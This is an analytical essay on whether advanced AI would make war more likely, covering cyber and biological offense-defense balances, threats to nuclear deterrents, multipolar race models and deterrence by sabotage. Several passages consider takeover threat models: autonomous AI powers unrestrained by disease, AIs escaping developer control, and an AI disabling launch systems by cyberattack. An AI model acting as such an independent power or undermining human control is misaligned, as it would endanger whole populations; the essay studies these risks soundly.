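But fixing them has become a bottleneck. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in July's monthly release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help with patching. A series of outages in November, at organizations including JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, suggests that hurried patches are causing failures.

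Slow patching changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before attackers use them, the attacker has 20*x*(1 − *x*/2) flaws available. This is 1.9 when *x* is 0.1, 7.5 when it is 0.5 and 9.9 when it is 0.9, so better tools keep helping the attacker.

The real figure may be better than half. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 61%. An equally good attacker, searching independently, would also find 77%, and 39% of those would still be unpatched. With 20 flaws, the attacker would have about 6 left to use, slightly more than at the worst point of the original model.

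Attackers can also do a lot of damage with publicly known flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes an operator who set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management server at the end of August, using flaws that had been public for four days. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organizations in 48 countries. Half of them were schools, so the campaign is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended military networks, but it shows how little time defenders now have to fix a flaw once it is public.

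*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers as multiplying around each unpatched flaw. In this model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. Finding flaws faster is therefore not enough if patching is still slower than the growth in attackers' activity.

Defenders may also adopt AI more slowly than attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI tools lack standard methods of quality assurance, which makes them hard to use where reliability is essential. Attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, add that software in critical infrastructure may go unpatched for years or decades, because the systems can't stop running or the developer has gone out of business. They expect frequently updated software,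 such as the Chrome browser, to withstand attacks better. An enemy at war could choose the worst-defended targets, so the damage may be worse than average security would suggest.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), however, reports contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. Attackers had no statistically significant advantage, even when a defense counted only if it kept the defender's services running. This result doesn't prove that attack and defense were equally easy, and contests leave out most of the old software and slow institutions that trouble real defenders. But the result suggests that much of attackers' current advantage comes from those problems and might not last.

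Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. AI could help by rewriting old code to be more secure, but AI coding assistants also sometimes introduce flaws. In 2026, attackers seem to have the advantage against organizations that patch slowly, while the balance is much less clear elsewhere.

### Biological weapons and drones

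Biological weapons look worse for defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a pathogen, which spreads by itself in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result may not apply, because no amount of spending gives full coverage against a disease nobody yet knows how to treat. AI might eventually develop vaccines quickly enough, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute them.

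In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon notes that states have some reasons not to use biological weapons, since they fear retaliation and might infect their own people. He is therefore somewhat more worried about individuals, non-state groups and laboratory accidents than about states. Unless it depended on human workers, an autonomous AI power might be less restrained than a state, because diseases can't infect software.

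The effect of larger drone swarms depends largely on whether a defender could fill the air around a target with its own drones. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is plausible, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers one after another. If defenders can do this, larger swarms would help attackers at first and defenders later; otherwise, attackers might keep their advantage.

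Fearon expects AI to favor defense in fighting over territory, because it would improve targeting and firepower on both sides, and attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. This applies only once both sides have the technology. Before then, whoever learns to use a new weapon first may gain from it, whether attacking or defending. Fearon observes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia.

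### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can be much weaker than its enemies in other ways and still be quite safe from invasion. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is minuscule compared with China's or South Korea's. Even if AI gave one state a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms, that state could not safely conquer a nuclear rival unless it could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or block nearly all of them.

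Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might make this possible. Better sensing might reveal where submarines are hiding. AI might also find every mobile missile launcher, or make missile defense good enough to prevent retaliation. They add that a superintelligence could invent weapons nobody has yet thought of.

Some advocates of an American race to superintelligence go further and expect a lead of only a few years, or perhaps even months, to be enough. They point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology two or three decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a short lead could have the same effect. Tiny drones might sneak into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, while robot factories built thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But Iraq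 had no nuclear weapons, and an attacker that missed even a few dozen of a nuclear power's warheads could lose as many cities.

#### Missile defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of missile defense gives some idea of how hard it would be to stop nearly every warhead. If *A* missiles face *D* interceptors and each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, the number that get through is

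*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose each interceptor works half the time and there is one for each missile. Then 50 of 100 missiles get through, or 500 of 1,000. Growth on both sides helps only the attacker, because defenders can't realistically deploy huge numbers of interceptors without some interfering with others.

Having many more interceptors than missiles would change this. If the defender fired ten interceptors at each of 1,000 missiles, only about one missile would get through on average. But if the attacker added nine convincing decoys for every warhead, the defender's 10,000 interceptors would be enough for only one per object, and 500 warheads would get through. So the robot-factory argument holds only if interceptors multiply much faster than missiles and decoys do.

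Fearon also points out that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia's concerns about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. A state that was worried enough could smuggle small weapons into an enemy's territory or hide them on the seabed. These measures might preserve deterrence, but they would create new risks of accidents and unauthorized use.

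#### Submarines, launchers and command systems

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. If there were 100 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Fearon adds that the attacker couldn't test the whole operation beforehand, so even a superintelligence would struggle to know its chance of success.

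Defenders could make the task harder still by using more decoys and moving weapons at random. If submarines became easy to find at sea, defenders could move some of them to large inland lakes, out of reach of an enemy's navy. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be intractable even for quantum computers.

The 37% figure assumes that failures are independent, but an AI that used a cyberattack to disable the system for sending launch orders might stop every weapon at once. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks and using codes on paper for the communications that remain. Fearon also thinks the system would probably be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

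Fearon makes a good case that a competent nuclear power could keep its deterrent if it saw the threat coming and had time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues name possible breakthroughs but don't show that these would work against countermeasures. The main weakness in Fearon's case is timing, because building submarines or reorganizing command systems takes years, and Fearon accepts that the speed of a response depends on politics and organizations. If a rival's abilities improved greatly in a few months, countermeasures that would work in principle might arrive too late. The deterrent of a state with only a few weapons in known places would also be much easier to defeat than that of Russia or the United States.

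An attacker that expected to lose everything by waiting might strike without being certain of success. An autonomous AI with widely dispersed copies might have much less to fear from retaliation than a government does.

### Technological maturity and the transition to it

Technological maturity is the state in which the powers have developed nearly every useful technology that physics permits. Nobody knows whether it would favor offense or defense, and the answer could differ between kinds of conflict. The case for defense is fairly good in software, because a program has a finite number of flaws and a mature defender might find them all before running the program. Physical attacks are harder to judge. Missile defense may never reach the point where more investment on both sides helps the defender, and distance might matter a great deal, particularly between star systems.

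Physics sets some limits on what an AI can predict. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses a plan of attack by tossing coins in private. An AI with no information about the tosses couldn't predict the plan. The same limit protects a submarine that moves at random. Because it helps both surprise attackers and hidden deterrents, it doesn't settle whether attack or defense would have the advantage.

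Once technology matured, powers would have less motive for preventive war, whether attack or defense had the advantage, because no rival would be about to invent something decisive. One power's resources could still outgrow another's, but probably less suddenly than its technology might pull ahead during takeoff.

The transition could be more dangerous than either today's world or one with mature technology. If better tools help attackers first and defenders later, rivals have to go through a period when attack is unusually easy. They are also unlikely to go through it at the same time, and a lead in tools can help the attacker further. In the software example, an attacker with far better tools knew of 12.6 flaws that the defender didn't, compared with at most 5 when the two sides were equal. In the model of Bressler and colleagues, armies are largest and wars longest when neither attack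 nor defense has a strong advantage, and a world that moves from strongly favoring defense to strongly favoring attack has to pass through that stage.

Mistaken beliefs about AI could lead a government to attack even if deterrence is secure. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, emphasizes that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. A government might attack because it wrongly believed its nuclear forces were about to become useless. Such mistakes seem especially likely during the transition, when nobody has had time to see how the new weapons perform.

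Experts disagree about whether it would be safer to go through this period quickly. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that racing is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. A fast transition would also leave less time to protect submarines or patch power grids. Speed therefore looks helpful only if defenses improve at least as fast as attacks. Governments and AI companies can influence this somewhat by giving defenders new tools before attackers get them.

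## Whether more AI powers means more risk

Every additional power can fight every existing one, so the number of possible wars grows faster than the number of powers. *N* powers make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for 2 powers, 10 for 5 and 45 for 10. If each pair has a 0.5% chance of going to war in any year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one war is 0.5% with 2 powers, 4.9% with 5 (1 − 0.995^10) and 20% with 10. Over a decade, the chance is about 5% with 2 powers and 90% with 10.

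The 0.5% is only an illustration, and independence between pairs is a strong assumption. Without it, the yearly risk for ten powers could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all the pairs fought in the same years, to 22.5%, if no two pairs ever fought in the same year. Some clustering seems likely, because one breakthrough might frighten every government at once, or several powers might rely on the same AI model and misread a crisis in the same way. Clustering doesn't change the average number of pairs at war each year, so it makes years with war rarer but worse, with more pairs fighting in each.

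Alliances have a similar effect. Suppose the ten powers form two alliances of five, and allies never fight each other. Then only 25 pairs can go to war, and the yearly risk falls from 20% to 12%. But if every war draws in all ten powers, the average number of powers at war in a given year rises from 0.44 to 1.2.

Outsiders can also deter a war. If two powers of strength 100 fight and the winner has 60 left, a third power that stayed out with 100 is now the strongest. An attacker with only one rival doesn't face this risk. But the same advantage gives the third power a reason to encourage the other two to fight.

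### Two poles or many

Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether adding great powers, or "poles", makes war more likely. Kenneth Waltz argued in a 1964 article and in later work that two poles are safest, because each superpower knows its main enemy and relies mostly on its own arms, so it can withstand the loss of an ally. With several poles, each needs allies, and an ally can drag it into war, as Austria-Hungary did to Germany in 1914. Powers may also stand aside, hoping another will stop an aggressor. Waltz accepted that two superpowers tend to overreact to each other, but thought this less dangerous than the miscalculations that come with many powers.

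Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer defended the opposite view, also in 1964. They argued that when there are many powers, two states that clash on one issue often need each other on another. An increase in one state's arms also alarms each rival less, because only some of those arms are likely to be aimed at it. Their best-known argument is that a conflict needs a good deal of attention to escalate into war, and a state with nine rivals can give each of them only a ninth of its attention on average.

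When each power divides its attention among more rivals, the effect on the risk of war depends on whose attention matters. If the risk for each pair is proportional to one side's attention, it falls from 0.5% a year with two powers to 0.056% with ten. The total with ten is then 2.5% a year, five times the risk with two. If war requires both sides to be preoccupied with each other, so that the risk for each pair is proportional to the product of their attention, the total with ten is under 0.3% a year, less than with two.

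Deutsch and Singer's argument that war is less likely when powers must divide their attention among more rivals looks weaker for AI powers, which could run another copy of a system to watch each new rival. Waltz's worry about miscalculation seems more serious for them, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a power with nine rivals might face any of 511 combinations of them. Data on past wars don't settle the dispute. Deutsch and Singer also doubted that a world of many powers would last, because some powers would eventually be destroyed and new ones might not replace them.

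### Disasters that need only one actor

Some catastrophes need only one actor. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay mostly sympathetic to a world of many AI powers, accepts that AI-enhanced biotechnology and cyberweapons could let numerous actors threaten civilization. This risk grows with the number of actors rather than the number of pairs of actors, but there could be far more actors because small groups count too. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 1% with ten actors and 63% with a thousand.

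An actor doesn't have to be malicious to start a disastrous war. Suppose several governments are considering whether to sabotage a leading AI project. Sabotage would in fact start such a war, but each government has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 5% with one government, 23% with five and 40% with ten. When anyone can act alone, whoever is most optimistic about acting determines whether it happens, a problem Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse.

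They suggest that actors in this position should defer to the group, for instance by voting. If sabotage required a majority of the five governments, its probability would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. Enemies are unlikely to hold such a vote, but allies could agree not to strike without each other's consent. Voting helps much less if everyone relies on the same faulty intelligence, because their mistakes are not independent.

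A single dominant power would avoid the curse, but rivals might start a preventive war to stop one from emerging. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that concentrating AI in one organization would also create a single point of failure and attract the people most ruthless in seeking power.

### Races among several developers

Race models are mostly about accidents, in which developers neglect safety to get ahead, then lose control of their AI. They are relevant to war because the developers may be rival states, and because an AI that escaped control could become another power.

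*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

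Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and would now face more risk if it did. The two are equal when

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or the team chooses full safety if this is more than 1. More teams means less safety, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about making its own victory dangerous.

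Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and when each knows everyone's. The table shows the results when enmity is 0.5. If μ is 1, a team can make up for any lack of capability by dropping its precautions, but capability matters much more if μ is 5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
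|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners on safety if its closest rival is nearly as capable, and the gap tends to be smaller with more teams. The exception is the fall from 3.0% to 1.3%, which occurs when teams know only their own capability. Such teams take risks only if their capability is low, and the best of five teams is less likely than the best of two to combine low capability with low safety.

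#### Whether sharing information helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, and they describe information as a hazard. But the model assumes that the highest-scoring team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters. "Decisiveness" sets how much a lead in score improves a state's chance of winning: a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance if decisiveness is 1, and 99% if it is 5. The paper finds that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close.

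Information about whether a rival is still racing may be more useful. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can race forever if each is slow to notice what the other is doing, but they always stop eventually if monitoring is fast enough. But fast monitoring can also tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

#### Newer models

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI development with different numbers of labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The increase in risk with more labs is informative, but the percentages are not forecasts, because Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which came from an AI Futures Project scenario.

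In Gan's model, labs race harder when there are more of them, for two reasons. Each lab accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard, so it ignores more of the harm its speed does to others. It also has more rivals it could take the commercial prize from. A lab will accept a month's delay only if this cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points when there are two labs, 8.3 when there are three and 10.6 when there are four. The overall trend is the same for one to five labs if each additional lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, although individual labs may then slow down.

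If every lab in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, however, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace they would choose together. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information might suggest the opposite, but it concerns teams that only learn how good their rivals are, not teams that share their discoveries. Real labs would probably publish late and keep some work private, so the incentive to race would partly return.

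Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

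Other recent models deal less with the number of powers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence. They find that a pause can be in both states' interests if losing control would be harmful enough. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' results, they expect that more players would make this less likely.

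Having more AI powers would not necessarily make a pact more likely to break down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models a race between two countries. Each is tempted to break a pact and accelerate if the increase in its chance of winning, multiplied by the advantage of being first, exceeds the harm from a riskier AGI. If the model is extended to more countries, and accelerating doubles a country's odds against each rival, it raises that country's chance of winning by 17 percentage points with two countries, 13 with five and 8 with ten. Each country would then be less tempted to cheat, though more countries could cheat. If accelerating helped much more than this, adding a few countries could increase the temptation.

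### Why extra rivals can discourage attack

The Lag-Attack-Defense model gives more reason for hope about having many AI powers, because each new rival makes attacking harder and defending more worthwhile. In the many-actor version, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count an attack as a victory only if it disables every rival, so the attacker has to beat each rival's lag and defense time and may have to divide its resources among several attacks. They also assume that one completed defense protects an AGI from all sides.

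Suppose the leader has a 92% chance of defeating each rival, independently of the others. Its chance of defeating them all falls to 72% with four rivals and 47% with nine. If the AGIs have no idea which of them is ahead, and only the leader's attack can succeed, an AGI that attacks has a 46% chance of victory when there are two AGIs, 14% when there are five and 5% when there are ten. In the earlier example, where victory was worth 100, peace 50 and a failed attack 40, attacking made sense if the chance of victory was above one in six. An AGI would therefore attack if it had one rival but not if it had four.

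This is a good argument that having many rivals makes a unipolar outcome less likely, but a weaker one that it makes war less likely. An AGI might gain a lot by destroying its closest competitor, even if others survived. If all the rivals ran similar software with the same flaw, a single attack might defeat them all, and the leader's chance of winning would go back up to 92%. A larger group is also more likely to include an AGI that wrongly thinks it can win (the unilateralist's curse).

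### Many AIs or one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one, provided these don't fight persistently. They base this partly on a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. A single superintelligence would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome. Among many, about 10% would be on humanity's side, and these might be enough to protect people, perhaps by forming coalitions, as small states do.

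The risk therefore depends heavily on how many aligned AIs humanity would need. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, then with ten AIs there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned but only a 7% chance that at least three are, which is worse than the 10% chance with a single AI. In a very large population, close to 10% of the AIs would almost certainly be aligned, so people would be fairly safe if they needed only 5% to be aligned and in serious trouble if they needed 20%.

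The ten AIs may not be independent, either. Developers who use similar data and training methods could easily make the same mistake. If the AIs always succeeded or failed together, there would be a 10% chance that all ten were aligned and a 90% chance that none were, so ten would be no safer than one. If they were equally likely to be fully correlated or independent, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be about 38%. Similar technology may also make developers more reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are more closely correlated.

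Building AIs in different ways would reduce the danger of a shared failure, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that it could also make them harder to align with a single method. Diversity might still be worthwhile if one aligned AI were enough. Even if it cut each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 7%, ten independent AIs would have a 52% chance of including at least one aligned AI.

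## Arguments that advanced AI would make war less likely

AI could also remove some causes of war. Fearon argues that two of the main obstacles to a peaceful settlement are private information and the inability to commit, and AI might reduce both. It might also make conquest less worthwhile or make states afraid to seek dominance. Better forecasts and the threat of sabotage could help prevent war during takeoff, but machine-enforced promises, great abundance and the foresight of superintelligences would mostly come later, perhaps after the shifts in power that make war tempting.

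### Better information and fewer mistakes

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other's signals and intentions, and that AGI could reduce these mistakes. For example, a government considering a blockade could use AGI to forecast its effects on the rival's domestic politics and the chance of escalation through proxies. If both sides' systems made similar forecasts, diplomats would have a common starting point. Kreps imagines governments and companies running their own simulators, with shared protocols for testing them. She thinks a single system run by the United Nations is implausible.

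AI might also reason better than leaders do under pressure. Rendall and colleagues cite Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne, among others, for the idea that AI might be less prone to the emotions and cognitive limits that distort human decisions. But they note Payne's later warning that an AI built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

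In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could help rivals negotiate despite private information. Rivals often can't reach a deal without revealing secrets, and revealing them would weaken their position. Each side could give its secrets to its own AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, output only the agreed deal and forget everything else. This would remove one reason for secrecy, but each side could still give its delegate false information to get better terms, so the delegates would need some way to check what their own governments told them.

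The main difficulty is that AI is hard to observe. Kreps accepts that developers can copy or conceal code in ways that are impossible with a missile force, and that a state may lose out if it is open about its AI while its rival is not. Kreps's argument therefore assumes that governments can see enough to follow one another's progress, perhaps by tracking computing power and energy use. These are useful signs of how much AI a country can run, but much weaker evidence of what the AI can do.

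AI also makes deception easier. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. The Metasophist's blog essay *AI and the Probability of Conflict* raises the concern that undetectable intrusions would make non-aggression pacts hard to enforce, though it concludes that AGI under human control would not greatly increase the chance of war.

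During takeoff, better forecasting could help with familiar questions, such as how a rival would respond to sanctions. It would probably help least with estimating the strength of the rival's newest AI, which is what a government considering preventive war would most want to know.

### Promises that machines can enforce

In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 60% to 98%, and A could not credibly promise to respect a 60–40 split afterward. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could make such promises believable. Two countries might verifiably restrict their automated militaries so that neither military could break a treaty, or have independent "treaty bots" enforce it. If A's army could not take B's 40, B would have no reason to fight now.

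#### Programs that read each other

A prisoner's dilemma shows how reading a rival's code could help prevent war. Two powers, A and B, each decide whether to attack, and the table gives A's payoff followed by B's.

| | B holds off | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds off | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

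Now suppose each power hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before acting. A submits a program that holds off if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If B submits the same program, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, even if they never deal with each other again. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of result a program equilibrium in 2004.

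This version is fragile, because one misplaced comma would lead to war. A more tolerant program could simulate its rival and copy whatever the rival does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in 2019. The program holds off without checking a small fraction of the time, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its rival and copies the rival's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, and always in peace. A rival that always attacks gets 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 on average, so it would do better to hold off and get 3.

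#### Proving which program is running

All this assumes that the program A shows B is the one that controls A's weapons. A could show B a peaceful program and run a different one. If B accepts the 60–40 split, it keeps 40 if the program is genuine and loses everything if it isn't. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B should accept only if it is more than 75% sure that the program is genuine. An honest A could offer B as much as 50 before A would prefer to fight, but B would still need to be more than 60% sure.

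Modern AI models are also far harder to understand than a short program, since their behavior depends on billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. A simple lock on each weapon would be easier to inspect than the AI in command, but B would have to know that it had found every weapon. Inspection can also be dangerous, because code that reveals A's intentions may reveal A's vulnerabilities too.

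#### Commitments that serve threats

A power that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. Suppose A irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 69. B should give in, because the remaining 31 is slightly better than the 30 it expects from war. But B could also commit to fight unless it gets 49, which would leave A with 51, slightly more than the 50 it expects from war. If both commit at the same time, their demands add up to 118 when only 100 is available, so they will fight even though each knows exactly how strong the other is.

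The two sides could prevent this collision by reading each other's code first, but that would also give each side a reason to commit before the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that blackmail favors reckless groups, because a group that values its own people's lives cannot credibly threaten to release a pathogen that would kill them. Binding agreements might also last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them.

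Machine-enforced promises look most useful once powers have automated their forces and can reliably inspect them. During takeoff, a state would have to trust new verification methods while its rival was gaining the ability to defeat them.

### Abundance

If AI makes everyone enormously richer, states may have less reason to fight over who gets what. Eric Drexler has long argued that a great expansion of resources could align rivals' interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that leaders who understood how much they could gain might care more about managing the transition to advanced AI well than about getting a slightly larger share. If the world reached abundance safely, even a small share could be worth more to a state than everything it could expect to win by fighting.

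The argument depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Suppose two powers can split 1,000 units evenly or fight for all of them, and the loser is left with 1. If a power values resources in proportion to their amount, and fighting is otherwise free, it should fight if its chance of winning is above about 50%. But if each tenfold increase is worth the same to it, it should fight only if its chance is above 90%. With a total of only 10 units, the second threshold would be 70%, so greater abundance makes this power more cautious. (This works because the loser misses out on the growth. If the loser's share grew in proportion to the total, the threshold would not change.)

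People are probably at least this cautious about their own incomes. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use somewhat more risk aversion, which would raise the 90% threshold to about 98%. They also cite evidence that rising incomes make war less likely.

However, governments may not treat power as people treat income. Growth that enriches two rivals equally won't satisfy a state that wants to be the stronger one, and only one state can be the strongest. Some AI systems might also have goals for which the thousandth unit of resources is as useful as the first. Rendall and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Jens Jørund Tyssedal arguing that AI cannot end scarcity. Competition could also continue in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country that claimed resources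 elsewhere first could come to dominate the others without fighting them.

Most of the abundance would come after takeoff, but the expectation of it could support a deal earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best time for a deal is before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could agree that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. The winner would no longer have a reason to share, so the deal would need a binding promise, which is hard to make during takeoff.

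### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attack because each could destroy the other in return. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would not make the bid, and the major powers would develop AI more slowly, with none far ahead.

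The attacks would form an escalation ladder, which might run from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to bombing data centers, with wider hostilities as a last resort. Starting with sabotage gives the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks has suggested that the red line could be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. He expects this to take months, which would leave time to notice and disrupt it.

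Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the assumption that states would find a rival's bid for superintelligence intolerable. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate all others, and that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for instance.

#### Differences from nuclear deterrence

A nuclear power can let its rival have nuclear weapons, and strike back only if the rival launches them. But a state might have no way to retaliate once its rival has finished building a superintelligence, so it would have to attack first, based on a forecast of what the project was about to achieve. MAIM therefore depends on a threat of preventive attack, which carries many of the dangers of preventive war.

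Wildeford and Delaney, who build partly on a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, find other differences between nuclear deterrence and threats to sabotage AI projects. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming and tell who was responsible. AI progress is gradual and may be invisible from outside, and a state might not know who had attacked it with AI. Nuclear retaliation is also very likely to work, whereas a country whose AI project is sabotaged can rebuild its data centers or move its training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage might not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was too dangerous.

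David Abecassis expands on the problem of red lines in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A model built to write software may also be good at AI research, and a developer can approach full automation of that research in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

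Deterrence may work without a clear line, though. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney observes that Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot them down, but the uncertainty still restrains it. Escalating sabotage could also show where the line is.

#### Whether delay is enough

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can return to a saved version of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If a state could gain world domination, the risk of a delay may not deter it. Its rivals would then have to threaten wider punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

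Delay may be more useful than Abecassis allows. Sabotage that sets the leader back by six months lets a rival six months behind catch up. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts stealing the leader's AI as sabotage, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything. But if both sides sabotage each other equally, progress slows and the gap stays the same.

In the same review, Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would slow AI down, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same numbers imply a 17% chance (0.7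 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases might end in limited retaliation, but others could lead to the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

#### Takeoff speed and the alternatives

MAIM could work only during takeoff, and only if takeoff is neither too fast nor too slow. Delaney suggests that China might not notice a very fast takeoff in time, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. The threat of sabotage is most relevant if takeoff lasts months to years.

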